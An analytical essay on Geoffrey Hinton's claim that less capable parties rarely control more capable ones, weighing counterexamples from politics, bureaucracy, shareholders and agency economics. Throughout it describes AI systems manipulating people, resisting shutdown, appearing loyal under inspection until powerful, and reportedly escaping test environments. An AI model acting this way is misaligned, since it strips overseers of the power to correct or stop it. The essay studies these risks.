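# When the Less Capable Control the More Capable: Human and Animal Cases as Objections to AI Loss-of-Control Arguments

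## The claim that smarter things are rarely controlled by less smart ones

In the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that shape what happens to them. Some arguments for expecting it are long and technical, but Geoffrey Hinton has repeated a very short one in interviews since 2023. Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, the systems of adjustable connections that learn from examples and underlie today's chatbots. He argues that AI will become more intelligent than people, and that less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones.

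Critics responded that presidents give orders to advisers who know far more than they do, and that a baby can get its parents out of bed at night. Hinton accepts the baby example, which he raises himself, but thinks the comparison with bosses is weak. Whether any of these cases counts against him depends on his exact claim, which has shifted over three years, and on what "control" means.

### What Hinton said, and how it changed

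On 1 May 2023 the New York Times broke the news that Hinton was leaving Google after a decade there. The next day he spoke to Jake Tapper on CNN, and Korn's *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'* quotes the passage that started the argument. Hinton said that if AI gets much smarter than people, it will be very good at manipulation because it will have learned that from people, and that there are "very few examples" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He added that such a system knows how to program, so it will find ways to get around the restrictions people put on it and to manipulate people into doing what it wants. He had no solution and was not sure that one existed.

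He used nearly the same words that day in an interview on the radio programme The World, reported in KSL's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google, says new tools could become 'master manipulators'*. He left open whether AI systems would have their own goals or whether people would somehow manage to control them and get their help.

In the CNN passage, Hinton says there are few cases of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, and he expects an AI system to get free through manipulation and programming skill. The critics' cases mostly answer the first claim. They bear on the second only where the more capable party could have talked or tricked its way out and did not.

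Hinton's wording about precedent soon changed. In June 2023 Leslie (2023), in *FLASHPOINTS #12*, quoted him as saying "I don't know any examples", without noting when or where. That is much stronger than "very few", and may just be an exaggerated memory of the original. By December 2024, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he was saying that there aren't many examples and that "the only good example I know of is a baby controlling a mother". He added that the two do not differ much in intelligence, and that evolution had to put a lot of work into the arrangement.

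A year later the claim had become narrower. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) reproduces in full an interview in which Hinton asks for examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent things. He then remarks that Donald Trump "isn't much less intelligent than normal people", and restates the question as one about *much* less intelligent things controlling *much* more intelligent ones. This excludes presidents, bosses and anyone else whose subordinates are only somewhat cleverer. His only example is still a baby controlling its mother, though in Stockholm he had said that the two don't differ much in intelligence. He doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps he meant then that mother and baby have the same kind of brain, and now that the baby cannot yet do much with it. The baby is an exception to his narrower claim only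 if the gap in intelligence is large.

In 2026 Hinton kept the narrow form of the claim. On the Big Technology podcast he asked his host, Alex Kantrowitz, how many examples he knew of where "a much smarter thing is controlled by a much less smart thing". *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a newsletter essay, records that Kantrowitz answered "Zero". That August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other systems, Hinton made the point without citing a precedent. He told CNN that people will not keep control of such systems "in the simple way of just outthinking them so they can't escape", as Egan (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI*. By October he had returned to the example of the mother and child, in a talk in Tenerife that IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) described.

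Hinton also told CNN in a recent interview that "We've never made things that are smarter than ourselves", according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. If he is right, no precedent is the same kind of case as smarter-than-human AI, so counting examples of Hinton's rule or his critics' exceptions cannot settle the matter.

### The argument in three lines

Intelligence is a difficult word to base an argument on. David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, complained to Leslie that Hinton had never defined it. Krakauer said that a Formula One car is faster than a person only on an even surface, and cannot climb stairs. His complaint about the missing definition still holds, although his description of the language models of 2023 as "Wikipedia plus" does not fit systems that break into other organisations' computers.

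It helps to speak of *capability* instead: how well a party can reach its goals across many tasks. Intelligence is one part of capability, and money, force, numbers and legal position are others. The *capability gap* is how far the stronger party exceeds the weaker one. Neither term requires a single scale on which one can rank a car, a runner and a chess program. It is enough to ask who tends to get what they are after, on the flat and on the stairs. With that substitution the argument runs:

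1. AI systems will become much more capable than people.
2. Less capable things rarely control much more capable ones.
3. So people will probably not control those AI systems.

Hinton bases line 1 on how neural networks learn. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he says that a chatbot has roughly one trillion connection strengths to the brain's 100 trillion, but thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any one person. This suggests to him that it has a better way of getting information into the connections. Identical copies of a model can also run on thousands of machines, learn different things, and share what they learned by copying connection strengths at trillions of bits a second, whereas people share knowledge in sentences at a few hundred bits a second. In December 2024 he guessed that there was an even chance of AI becoming smarter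 than people in somewhere between four and 19 years. The critics direct almost all of their cases at line 2, or at the step from line 2 to line 3, rather than at line 1.

Line 3 includes the word "probably", and Hinton hedges it more than many of his readers do. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reported that in October 2023 he told an audience his guess was that AI would take over. In Stockholm he said that people who are sure of a takeover are crazy, and so are people who are sure that all will be well. Line 3 also contains no prediction of harm. An AI system that nobody controls might still treat people well, and Hinton now hopes for this. Rogelberg (2025) reported his proposal to give AI something like a maternal instinct. To conclude that harm would follow, one has to add that the system's goals would conflict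 with people's. Hinton expects some conflict because he thinks any system that can set its own intermediate goals will see that it has to stay in existence to achieve its other goals, and so will resist people who try to turn it off.

Similar arguments came earlier. In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Hinton remembers this as about one sentence, roughly to the effect that "we're finished", though he grants that Turing did not put it like that. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a comparison with gorillas, which are stronger than people but now depend on human decisions for their survival because people are cleverer. The comparison supports line 2 when the gap in intelligence is very large. But gorillas never controlled humans, whereas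 people begin with control over the AI systems they build, and the question is whether they can keep it.

### What a counterexample can do

A single good counterexample would refute the claim that less capable things never control more capable ones, but Hinton said "rarely", and he supplied a counterexample himself. Enough counterexamples would in principle make "rarely" false, but whether there are enough depends on which cases count. If every office where the manager is less clever than someone on the staff counts, the less intelligent routinely control the more intelligent all over the world. From 2025, Hinton counted only pairs with a very large gap in intelligence, which excludes these offices.

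The remaining sample is thin because almost every pair with a very large gap has humans on the stronger side and an animal on the other. The many precedents for line 2 are therefore largely the success of one species counted many times. By narrowing the claim, Hinton made it harder to refute but also left less evidence for it.

The more promising target is the step to line 3, which goes from what usually happens in a broad class of pairs to what will probably happen in one new pair. That step is sound only if nothing else known about the new pair makes a difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weaker party controls the stronger in 50 of 1,000 unequal pairs. Someone who knows only that a new pair is unequal should put the chance of such control at 5 percent. But suppose also that in 60 of the 1,000 pairs the weaker party holds something the stronger cannot do without, and that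 45 of the 50 successes are among those 60. The chance is then 45 in 60, or 75 percent, if the new pair has that feature, and 5 in 940, or about half of one percent, if it doesn't.

A case weakens the conclusion about AI only if it resembles the AI situation in whatever made control possible. A counterexample can also strengthen the argument it was meant to rebut. In the invented figures, someone who learns why the 45 weaker parties kept control, and then learns that people would not have that advantage over AI, should be more worried than the 5 percent figure alone would make them. Hinton, for example, grants that the baby controls the mother, but he attributes this to how evolution shaped mothers and points out that nobody has yet shaped AI in an equivalent way.

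### The cases, and the difference between control and steering

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expects people to be the bosses of superintelligent AI, as Entrepreneur reported from an Nvidia conference in 2025. Shareholders hold power over executives who know the business much better than they do, and economists have studied such relations extensively as those between principals (who delegate a task) and agents (who carry it out). Child kings and feeble emperors gave orders to regents, guards and armies that could have removed them and sometimes did. Infants get years of care from adults. Parasites change their hosts' behavior, and people spend their working lives growing wheat and spend considerable money on cats. People also already supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task being supervised.

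Letters printed in the Guardian on 3 January 2025 under the title *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025) offer two further cases. They respond to an article in which Hinton again named mother and baby as the only example he could think of in which the less intelligent controls the more intelligent. Rachel Withers, citing philosophers such as Bruno Latour and Jane Bennett, replies that things with little or no intelligence, like coronaviruses, regulate human behaviour all the time. George Burt proposes slavery and political oppression, whose success, he argues, has nothing to do with any difference in intelligence between oppressors and oppressed.

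Withers is right that a virus changed how billions of people lived, but that doesn't settle whether it controlled them. *Control* is the power to set what another party aims at, and to correct, stop or replace that party when it departs from the aim. *Steering* is changing some of another party's behaviour without the power to correct or stop it in general. A taxi passenger has control because they name the destination, can object to the route, and can get out and hail another cab. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb and makes the driver swerve is only steering. The swerve may be a bigger effect than any the passenger had, but the driver is still going where the passenger said.

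By that standard, the coronavirus steered people, because it caused them to stay at home, even though it could not stop them from developing vaccines. This matters for the AI argument because people want to keep the power to correct and stop AI systems. If they could only affect what those systems do, as a virus or a pedestrian can affect what people do, they would already have lost control.

Burt's case turns on the other term. Slaveholders did not have to be cleverer than the people they enslaved, because they had the weapons, the courts and the state on their side. If line 2 is about intelligence, this is a fair hit: differences in intelligence did not decide who controlled whom. If line 2 is about capability, slaveholders were the stronger party, and the case fits the rule. Some comfort for people follows from this, since they now hold the weapons and the courts, and being clever is not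 by itself enough to take these away. Hinton's answer would be that a much smarter system needs only to be able to talk. He told Zhao that Trump did not go to the Capitol himself on 6 January 2021; he talked, and other people went. How far persuasion can make up for a lack of money, force and legal standing is one of the real points of disagreement here, and examples of clever people who stayed poor and powerless do not settle it, because no person has been as persuasive as Hinton expects *superhuman AI* to be. (The term means a system that exceeds the best humans at nearly all tasks, planning and persuasion included.)

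### Four questions for every case

The definitions and the logic of counterexamples give four questions to ask about any case in which the weaker seem to control the stronger.

1. *Is the party in charge really less capable?* A president may know less economics than the staff and still have the police, the budget and the constitution behind the office. If the party in charge is ahead once money, force, numbers and legal position go into the count, the case is no exception to line 2. It may still hold a lesson about how to keep such advantages.

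2. *Is it control, or only steering?* A simple test is dismissal. Hinton uses it himself: "an assistant is someone you can fire", but "you can't fire your mother", he said, in remarks that TechCentral.ie (2026) quoted. His own favourite example may therefore not be one of control in the sense that matters most for AI.

3. *What holds the stronger party in place?* It may be law, pay, affection, fear of rivals, or a need for something that only the weaker party can supply. This is where resemblance to AI has to show up. Each of these can also fail in its own way, and Hinton's complaint about kill switches is an example. A switch that turns off an AI system works only as long as the person in charge of it is willing to use it, and he expects a much smarter system to explain to that person why using it would be a disaster: the electricity would stop, and people would starve.

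4. *What happens when that fails?* Some weaker parties lose control for a while and get it back. Others suffer an *unrecoverable failure*, one after which they can no longer regain control. Hinton puts AI takeover in the second group. "You don't get a second chance", he told the Guardian in October 2026, in an interview that Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reported, and nobody can rerun the game. If he is right about that, an arrangement that fails now and then and gets repaired, which is a fair description of a good many human institutions, would be a poor model for AI even if the weaker party really were in charge most of the time.

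## Political leaders and their expert staff

The most obvious objection to Hinton's rule is that presidents and ministers give orders to people who know more than they do. LeCun, who worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s and later shared the Turing Award with him, has made this objection in the most detail. In 2023 the two disagreed publicly about whether smarter machines would take charge.

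### LeCun's argument

The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports a 2023 social media post in which LeCun said he expected AI systems to become more intelligent than humans in every domain. He thought humans would still be the "apex species" because that status depends on setting the agenda, which he did not think intelligence decides.

LeCun argued that the smartest people do not rule the rest, and that the people who want to rule are mostly not the smartest. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, but the leaders still make the decisions, and most of the staff have no wish to take over. LeCun thinks evolution gave an urge to dominate to species that live in hierarchies. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have this urge, although they are less clever than people. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and he says they lack it. Adult male orangutans do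 fight one another, however, which weakens the example. AI systems did not evolve this way. Developers choose their goals, and LeCun wrote that developers will design AI to be "like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

He repeated the argument to The Hub (2023) before the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat. At the Nvidia conference in 2025, he promised every person a team of superintelligent AI systems and added that he likes working with people smarter than he is (Shibu, 2025, *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'*).

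In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gives the theory behind this. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and holds that the goal itself comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." People can reason and also want to dominate rivals and pile up resources because natural selection, which is competitive, produced both traits. Pinker knows of no law that would force a designed system to combine them.

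Hinton argues from what usually happens when one party is more capable than another. LeCun and Pinker reply that those outcomes depended on a motive to take control, that nearly all the stronger parties were evolved animals with that motive, and that an AI system need not have it. This is a better argument than a list of unintelligent presidents. Many very able people don't want to run the organizations they work for. If designers can deliberately build AI systems that combine high ability with no desire for control, those systems will lack the motive that led to the earlier outcomes.

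### How clever leaders are

Sweden has unusually good records for checking whether leaders really are less clever than their staff. For decades its armed forces tested almost every young man at 18 or 19. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched the results for men born from 1951 to 1980 to lists of everyone who had stood for municipal council or parliament between 1982 and 2010. A written test of reasoning and of numerical, verbal, spatial and technical understanding gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9, with each point equal to half a standard deviation. A psychologist then interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and rated their potential as military leaders on traits such as perseverance and tolerance of stress. The young men had a reason to try, because good results led to better postings.

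The future politicians did well. Mayors had scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament about 0.84, which comes to roughly 10 and 13 points on an IQ scale. Elected politicians had also outscored their own brothers, by 70 percent as much as they outscored the population, so family background explains only a small part of their lead. But several other professions did better still on the written test. These are the men's average scores in 2011, from Dal Bó and colleagues:

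| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

So LeCun is right that the cleverest people don't rule, at least in Sweden, but the gap is small. The average academic economist scores about a third of a standard deviation, or five IQ points, above the average member of parliament, and the average doctor scores about eight points above. The politicians beat the economists on the leadership score by a similar margin. These figures cover only men and describe members of parliament rather than prime ministers, and Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extrapolating from one country. They also compare politicians with whole professions,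 and an economist who advises a finance minister may be well above the average for his. Even so, these gaps are much smaller than the one Hinton has in mind.

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same military tests to study business leaders, LeCun's other example. Its sample has 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above 10 billion kronor, about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83 percent of men on the cognitive test and 92 percent in the psychologist's interview. About one man in six therefore scored higher on the cognitive test than the median head of a large company. Adams and colleagues also estimated how much each trait counted towards becoming a chief executive, giving the interview score a weight of 58 percent, the cognitive score 31 percent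 and height 12 percent. By their calculation, an extra centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points.

That fits LeCun's first claim well, but it fits his second, that able people mostly don't want the top job, much less well. For every man running a large company, more than 100 men with a better combination of traits were working in lower management. About 18,000 men, a third of all those who scored above the median large-company chief executive on the combined measure, had gone into management, and 3,610 of them were running smaller firms. There are few top posts, and other people held them. Adams and colleagues conclude that preferences alone cannot explain why these men did not reach the top.

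Some able subordinates are content with their position, and others would take their boss's job if it were open. Leaders can find it hard to tell the two apart, since both do the work and follow instructions. Only the contented ones resemble the AI system that LeCun wants to build, because external constraints are what keep the others subordinate.

### The organisation behind the leader

A president who is slightly less clever than the chief economist keeps control without out-thinking him, because the economist cannot sign a law, order an arrest or move public money. If the economist tried, thousands of people would refuse to help, because the rules give those decisions to somebody else.

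In *Economy and Society* (English edition, 1968), the German sociologist Max Weber described how a modern bureaucracy produces this result. Each official has a fixed area of duty and a superior. The office keeps its knowledge in written files and owns the money and equipment its officials use. Weber compared the ordinary official to a cog in a machine that only the people at the very top could start or stop. Officials also owe their loyalty to the office rather than to whoever holds it. Weber noted that an invading army can run a conquered country's administration by replacing the top officials. Bismarck had spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him, and was surprised when they carried on after his resignation as if nothing much had happened.

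The economist is therefore under the control of an organisation with laws, police, a budget, files and many other economists, which is far more capable than any one adviser. In that respect, the case is not an exception to Hinton's rule.

The case does show that many moderately able people can keep a much abler person within a job description, provided that nearly all of them follow the same rules. Pinker relies heavily on this point. He notes that rich democracies have long had the technology to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom but have not done so, because such decisions depend far more on norms and institutions than on technology. He also thinks that an AI system seeking power would fail without human cooperation, since people would have to give it control of the factories, the power supply and the robots.

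How reassuring this is depends on who works in the organisation. A human adviser works among colleagues who are about as clever as he is and don't share his private plans. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who argued against LeCun in the Munk Debate, told The Hub that competition will remove those colleagues. He expects companies run by humans to lose to companies with an AI chief executive, and armies with human generals and countries with human governments to lose to AI-run rivals too. If he is right, people will hand control of factories to AI to stay competitive, without anyone having to trick them.

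An organisation gets most of its knowledge from its staff, so when AI systems fill the expert posts, its leaders cannot easily get a second opinion from anyone as able. If the systems are copies of one model, a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them, and asking another adviser is almost the same as asking the first one again. The staff analogy works best for a few AI advisers in an institution that humans otherwise run, and worst for the arrangement LeCun himself predicted in 2025, in which superintelligent systems make up the staff.

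### What keeps officials in line

Human leaders already have some trouble with their experts. Weber thought a political master is always "a dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials, whether the master is a king, an elected president, a parliament or the voters. Officials widen the gap by keeping what they know secret. Diplomacy and military planning need some secrecy, but in Weber's view officials keep much more secret than that, and prefer a parliament that knows too little to interfere.

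Weber's example is Frederick the Great, king of Prussia from 1740 to 1786 and one of Europe's most absolute monarchs. Frederick issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. Weber writes that they came to nothing because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Prussia did not abolish serfdom until 1807. The landowning nobles who lived off serf labour had reason to want the decrees to fail, so the king's lack of expertise was probably not his only weakness. The case is still a good one because, on paper, he had every power that control requires. He could set the aim and dismiss anyone who departed from it. But he depended on the same officials to carry out the order and to tell him whether anyone had done so.

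Frederick's officials disagreed with him about one policy, serfdom, and got their way through inaction. None of them wanted his throne, and he kept his crown, his army and the power to dismiss them. "The leader still calls the shots" is only roughly true of politics, because leaders can remove people but still lose many decisions.

Weber also described how rulers try to keep control of their experts. They appoint councils of specialists and set one expert to check another, so that the ruler hears several versions of the facts and nobody can secretly influence a decision. They also dismiss inconvenient officials, which is easy when others are waiting for promotion and officials have no income besides their pay. Officials with their own wealth and standing are harder to control. Weber's example is the "canal rebels", well-connected Prussian officials who in 1899 helped vote down a canal that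 the emperor wanted. He thought that a constitutional king often controls his experts better than an absolute one, because public criticism gives him information that has not passed through them first. He also observed that being indispensable does not in itself give experts power, since slaves were indispensable in slave economies and gained no power from it.

Modern legislatures face the same problem with hundreds of agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can handle it (summarized in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides). In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field visits and holding hearings, which takes a lot of time. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies,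 and waits for complaints. If a farm agency misapplies a subsidy, senators don't have to study its files to find out, because the farmers who lost money will write in.

Fire alarms are the more interesting of the two for the argument about AI, because they let a less expert party supervise a more expert one without acquiring the same expertise. The legislator does not need to understand what the agency knows, as long as someone outside feels the harm, can trace it to the agency, and gets a hearing while the harm can still be repaired. In theory, unpredictability can also help, because a cautious agency head who cannot guess how hard the legislature will punish an inflated budget request will inflate it less.

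Political scientists disagree about how well legislative oversight works. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that officials systematically use their knowledge to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. The other sees a great deal of oversight and assumes that it is enough. Terry Moe, a critic of the second camp, objected that its theories show how congressional control might work without showing that anyone should expect it, according to a student summary of his critique (Wikisum, *Moe*). Members of Congress respond to an alarm when doing so can win them votes, so an agency that has drifted far from what Congress intended can be left alone for years if voters don't object.

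So even among humans, where the gaps in ability are small and supervisors have a range of tools, supervision of experts is patchy. This is tolerable partly because officials' aims are fairly close to everyone else's. They live in the country they administer, send their children to its schools and retire on its pensions. When an official quietly gets their way over a regulation, the damage is usually limited.

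### Staff who do not want the top job

LeCun's critics mainly object to his claim about design. He says that people *will* design AI to be like the able and unambitious staff member, but he does not say how. Designing such a system is the hard part, because most of the worry about control would already be over if designers could reliably produce a system with no goals that conflict with human ones.

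The critics are right about this, I think most readers will agree, though the staff example does prove something. 

The example of expert staff shows that highly capable people can be content as subordinates, which refutes the claim that every intelligent system must try to dominate. It doesn't show how to produce such people, because employers pick them from a large pool, watch them for years, and let go of the ones who turn out badly.

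Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals implies that intelligence brings neither a wish to dominate nor a wish to serve, so everything depends on the goals a system ends up with. Two parties can come into conflict without either seeking power if they want different things and one of them can get its way, as Frederick found with officials who did not want his job. LeCun argued in his post that an AI system would not have survival as its primary goal. Hinton worries that it might pursue survival as an intermediate goal, and a lack of animal drives does not rule that out.

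LeCun was more cautious when speaking to The Hub than in his post. He compared AI safety to jet engine safety, which nobody could have worked out in 1930, before anyone had built a jet engine. He had a design in mind for controllable AI, but "we haven't built" it, he said, "so we don't know if it works". He called the language models of the time "intrinsically unsafe", doubted that scaling them up would reach human-level intelligence, and bet that they would disappear within five years. More than three of those years have passed, and the leading companies are still building on language models. By LeCun's account, then, the systems that companies are now making more capable are not like the staff member he described.

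The critics' second point is that some dictators began as trusted staff. Stalin is the standard example. In 1922 he became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, which his colleagues took for an administrative job, and he used its power over appointments to fill the party with people who owed him their posts. Within a year Lenin, who was seriously ill, dictated a note urging the party to remove Stalin from the post, but the party kept him. Stalin had not needed force up to that point, and his usefulness had made him hard to remove.

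An AI system with goals of its own might get further by the same route than by open defiance. It could do what people ask and do it well, because people give more authority and resources to whatever serves them well. People could not distinguish it from LeCun's ideal employee by its behaviour until it no longer needed their approval. This is only a possibility, and history offers far more loyal civil servants than Stalins. But one disloyal general secretary may bring down a country that could survive a thousand disloyal clerks, because each clerk has little power. The risk from AI therefore depends on how much authority people give a system before they can tell whether it is loyal.

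Pinker finds it absurd that people clever enough to build such a system would give it control of the world without testing it first. LeCun similarly argues that if AI turns out not to be safe, people will not build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars. Both arguments depend on people discovering the fault in time. Engineers could see the danger of a nuclear-powered car before anyone put one on the road, and the car could not hide that danger by behaving well during an inspection, as an AI system might.

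## Shareholders and company executives

Shareholders also hand power to people whose loyalty they cannot check in advance. Most owners of a large company never read any of its contracts or visit its factories, but they still collect dividends and occasionally get a chief executive removed. Economists have studied this arrangement with mathematical models since the 1970s. In 2019 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used their work to argue against a prediction that people would lose control of AI.

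### How scattered owners direct managers

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described large American companies whose owners no longer ran them. When a railway has many thousands of shareholders, none of them has much reason to study its accounts, since whoever does so does all the work and gets a tiny part of the benefit. The managers end up deciding what the company does, even though they may own hardly any of it.

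*Theory of the Firm* (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, analyses the losses caused by conflicts of interest between managers and shareholders. For example, if a company jet costs $1 million more than it brings in, a manager who owns the whole company bears the full loss. A manager who owns 5 percent loses only $50,000 and the other shareholders lose the rest, so the jet is more attractive to that manager. Jensen and Meckling called the losses from such conflicts *agency costs*. These include the money that owners spend on monitoring managers, the money that managers spend on proving their good faith, and the losses that occur despite these efforts.

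Shareholders are not obviously the less capable party. Chief executives did well on the Swedish army's tests, but some shareholders are clever too, and a big pension fund can hire analysts. Shareholders also have money and legal authority. They know less than the executives about the particular company, such as whether a new product works, and most don't have time to find out.

Shareholders cannot give executives orders. In an American company they elect a board of directors, which hires, pays and dismisses the chief executive. The power to replace the chief executive is a form of control, but shareholders have it only through the board. Directors meet several times a year and get most of their information from the executives they supervise, which puts them in much the same position as Weber's parliaments.

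Other devices partly make up for this. Pay in shares gives executives a stake in the company's share price, so they bear more of the cost of the jet. Outside auditors check the accounts. A takeover can remove managers whom the board has left alone. If they run the company badly, its share price falls, and a buyer can then acquire most of the shares cheaply, replace the managers and profit when the price recovers. The small shareholders only have to accept an offer for their shares, and need not understand what the managers did wrong. Shareholders can also sue. American judges rarely overrule an honest decision that turned out badly, but they do act against executives who enrich themselves at the company's expense.

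Executives have found ways around most of these controls. Pay in shares also rewards a manager who raises the share price by faking profits. Auditors are paid by the companies they audit and may not want to lose a client. Managers can fight off a takeover with a "poison pill", a rule that lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount.

### How often executives cheat

Fraud is one measure of how often shareholders' control of executives fails, but it is hard to count because the public only learns of cases that are caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) addressed this problem by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron.

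Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke that autumn, all its clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reason to look for fraud, as did journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). Dyck and colleagues looked at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, too early for the extra scrutiny to have deterred them. On the measures they trust most, such frauds came to light about three times as often at former Andersen clients as at other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, then at most about a third of frauds come to light in ordinary times, and presumably fewer, because the new auditors would have missed some too.

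"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that 10 percent of large public companies in the US commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 14 percent. It calculates that this fraud destroys 1.6 percent of the value of all shares each year, or $830 billion in 2021. All of it is alleged fraud, since the companies settled these cases before a court could rule on intent. The estimate also depends on the assumption that Arthur Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than those of other auditors. The best evidence for this is earlier research that found Andersen's audits no worse than those of other firms.

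These estimates have changed over time. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), a draft of the same study, estimated that one large company in seven was committing fraud and that only a quarter of frauds came to light. *Fraud Power Laws*, an accounting study of how the sizes of frauds are distributed, reports that other researchers' estimates of the share of firms that misreport in a given year range from 10 to 22 percent.

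So the owners of most large companies are not the victims of fraud in a given year, and most of those who are don't find out. Investors put up with the loss because 1.6 percent a year is small next to what shares have usually returned. But managers can also fail shareholders without breaking the law. A manager who coasts or buys an unnecessary company jet may leave no false accounts for a new auditor to discover.

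### A model of hidden effort

Economists study coasting with a simple model. Suppose an owner hires a manager to run a project that pays the owner 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the manager works hard, the project has an 80 percent chance of success, but the effort is as unpleasant to the manager as losing 10. If the manager coasts, there is no such burden, and the project has a 40 percent chance of success. The owner sees the result but not the effort. Pay cannot go below zero, so the owner cannot fine the manager for a failure.

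If the owner could see the effort, there would be no difficulty, because the owner could pay 10 for hard work and nothing for coasting, and would keep 80 − 10 = 70 on average. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, cites a textbook by Laffont and Martimort for the general result that a principal could write a contract that controls the agent perfectly if the agent had no private information, even when the two want different things.

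Once effort is hidden, a fixed salary doesn't work, because the manager gets it either way. The owner has to pay a bonus *b* for success, and the manager will work hard only if that is worth at least as much as coasting:

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*

The bonus must therefore be at least 25. At that level the manager can expect 0.8 × 25 − 10 = 10, and the owner can expect 0.8 × (100 − 25) = 60. If the owner paid no bonus and accepted that the manager wouldn't work hard, the owner could expect only 40.

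The manager would have taken the job for anything above zero, so the 10 is a gain. Economists call this an *agency rent*, which is what an agent gains beyond the minimum needed to hire it, because the principal cannot see all it knows or does. Competition does not remove this rent here. If a rival offers to do the job for a bonus of 20, the owner should refuse, because a manager on that bonus can expect 6 from working hard and 8 from coasting. The rent would disappear if managers could bear the losses themselves, for instance by buying the project from the owner for 70 and keeping whatever it yields, but few managers have that much money.

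Now suppose the manager becomes better at the job, so that hard work succeeds 90 percent of the time while coasting still succeeds 40 percent. Hard work now makes more difference to the result, so a smaller bonus, 20, is enough to make it worthwhile. The manager's rent falls to 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, and the owner's expected profit rises to 0.9 × 80 = 72.

The table shows these cases, along with one in which the manager gets better only at coasting.

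| Case | Chance of success, working hard / coasting | Bonus | Manager's rent | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner sees the effort | 0.8 / 0.4 | none (pay of 10 for hard work) | 0 | 70 |
| Effort is hidden | 0.8 / 0.4 | 25 | 10 | 60 |
| Manager gets better at hard work | 0.9 / 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Manager gets better at coasting | 0.8 / 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 53.3 |

### Hanson's argument from the agency literature

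Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described two ways people might lose influence over the world. In one, AI systems get better at whatever people can measure, so companies raise profits by manipulating their customers and police forces reduce complaints without making anybody safer. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence and meet every standard people apply to them until they are strong enough to stop meeting those standards.

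Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, took this to mean that AI systems would collect such large rents, and serve their principals so badly, that people would end up far worse off than if they had never hired the AIs. He found nothing in the economics of agency to support that. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when more of what they know and do is hidden, when results are noisier, when an agent is hard to replace and when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are still modest. Hanson expected both the losses and the benefits to grow roughly in proportion to the amount of work people delegate.

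The hidden-effort model shows what he had in mind. The manager already reasons without error. If the owner offers a bonus of 24 instead of 25, the manager will notice that hard work is now worth 9.2 and coasting 9.6, and will coast. With a bonus of 25, the owner still gets 60 out of a possible 70. If the project doubles in size, so that success pays 200 and hard work costs 20, then the bonus, the rent and the owner's share all double too. When the manager got better at hard work, the owner gained 12.

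The last row of the table is an exception, since a manager who gets better at coasting leaves the owner worse off, at about 53 instead of 60. This happens in real jobs, where an able employee can do passable work in half the time and spend the rest on something else. But this loss is far smaller than the catastrophe Christiano seemed to be predicting, and Hanson's point was about the size of the loss. He suspected that even a child monarch would do better with smarter advisers.

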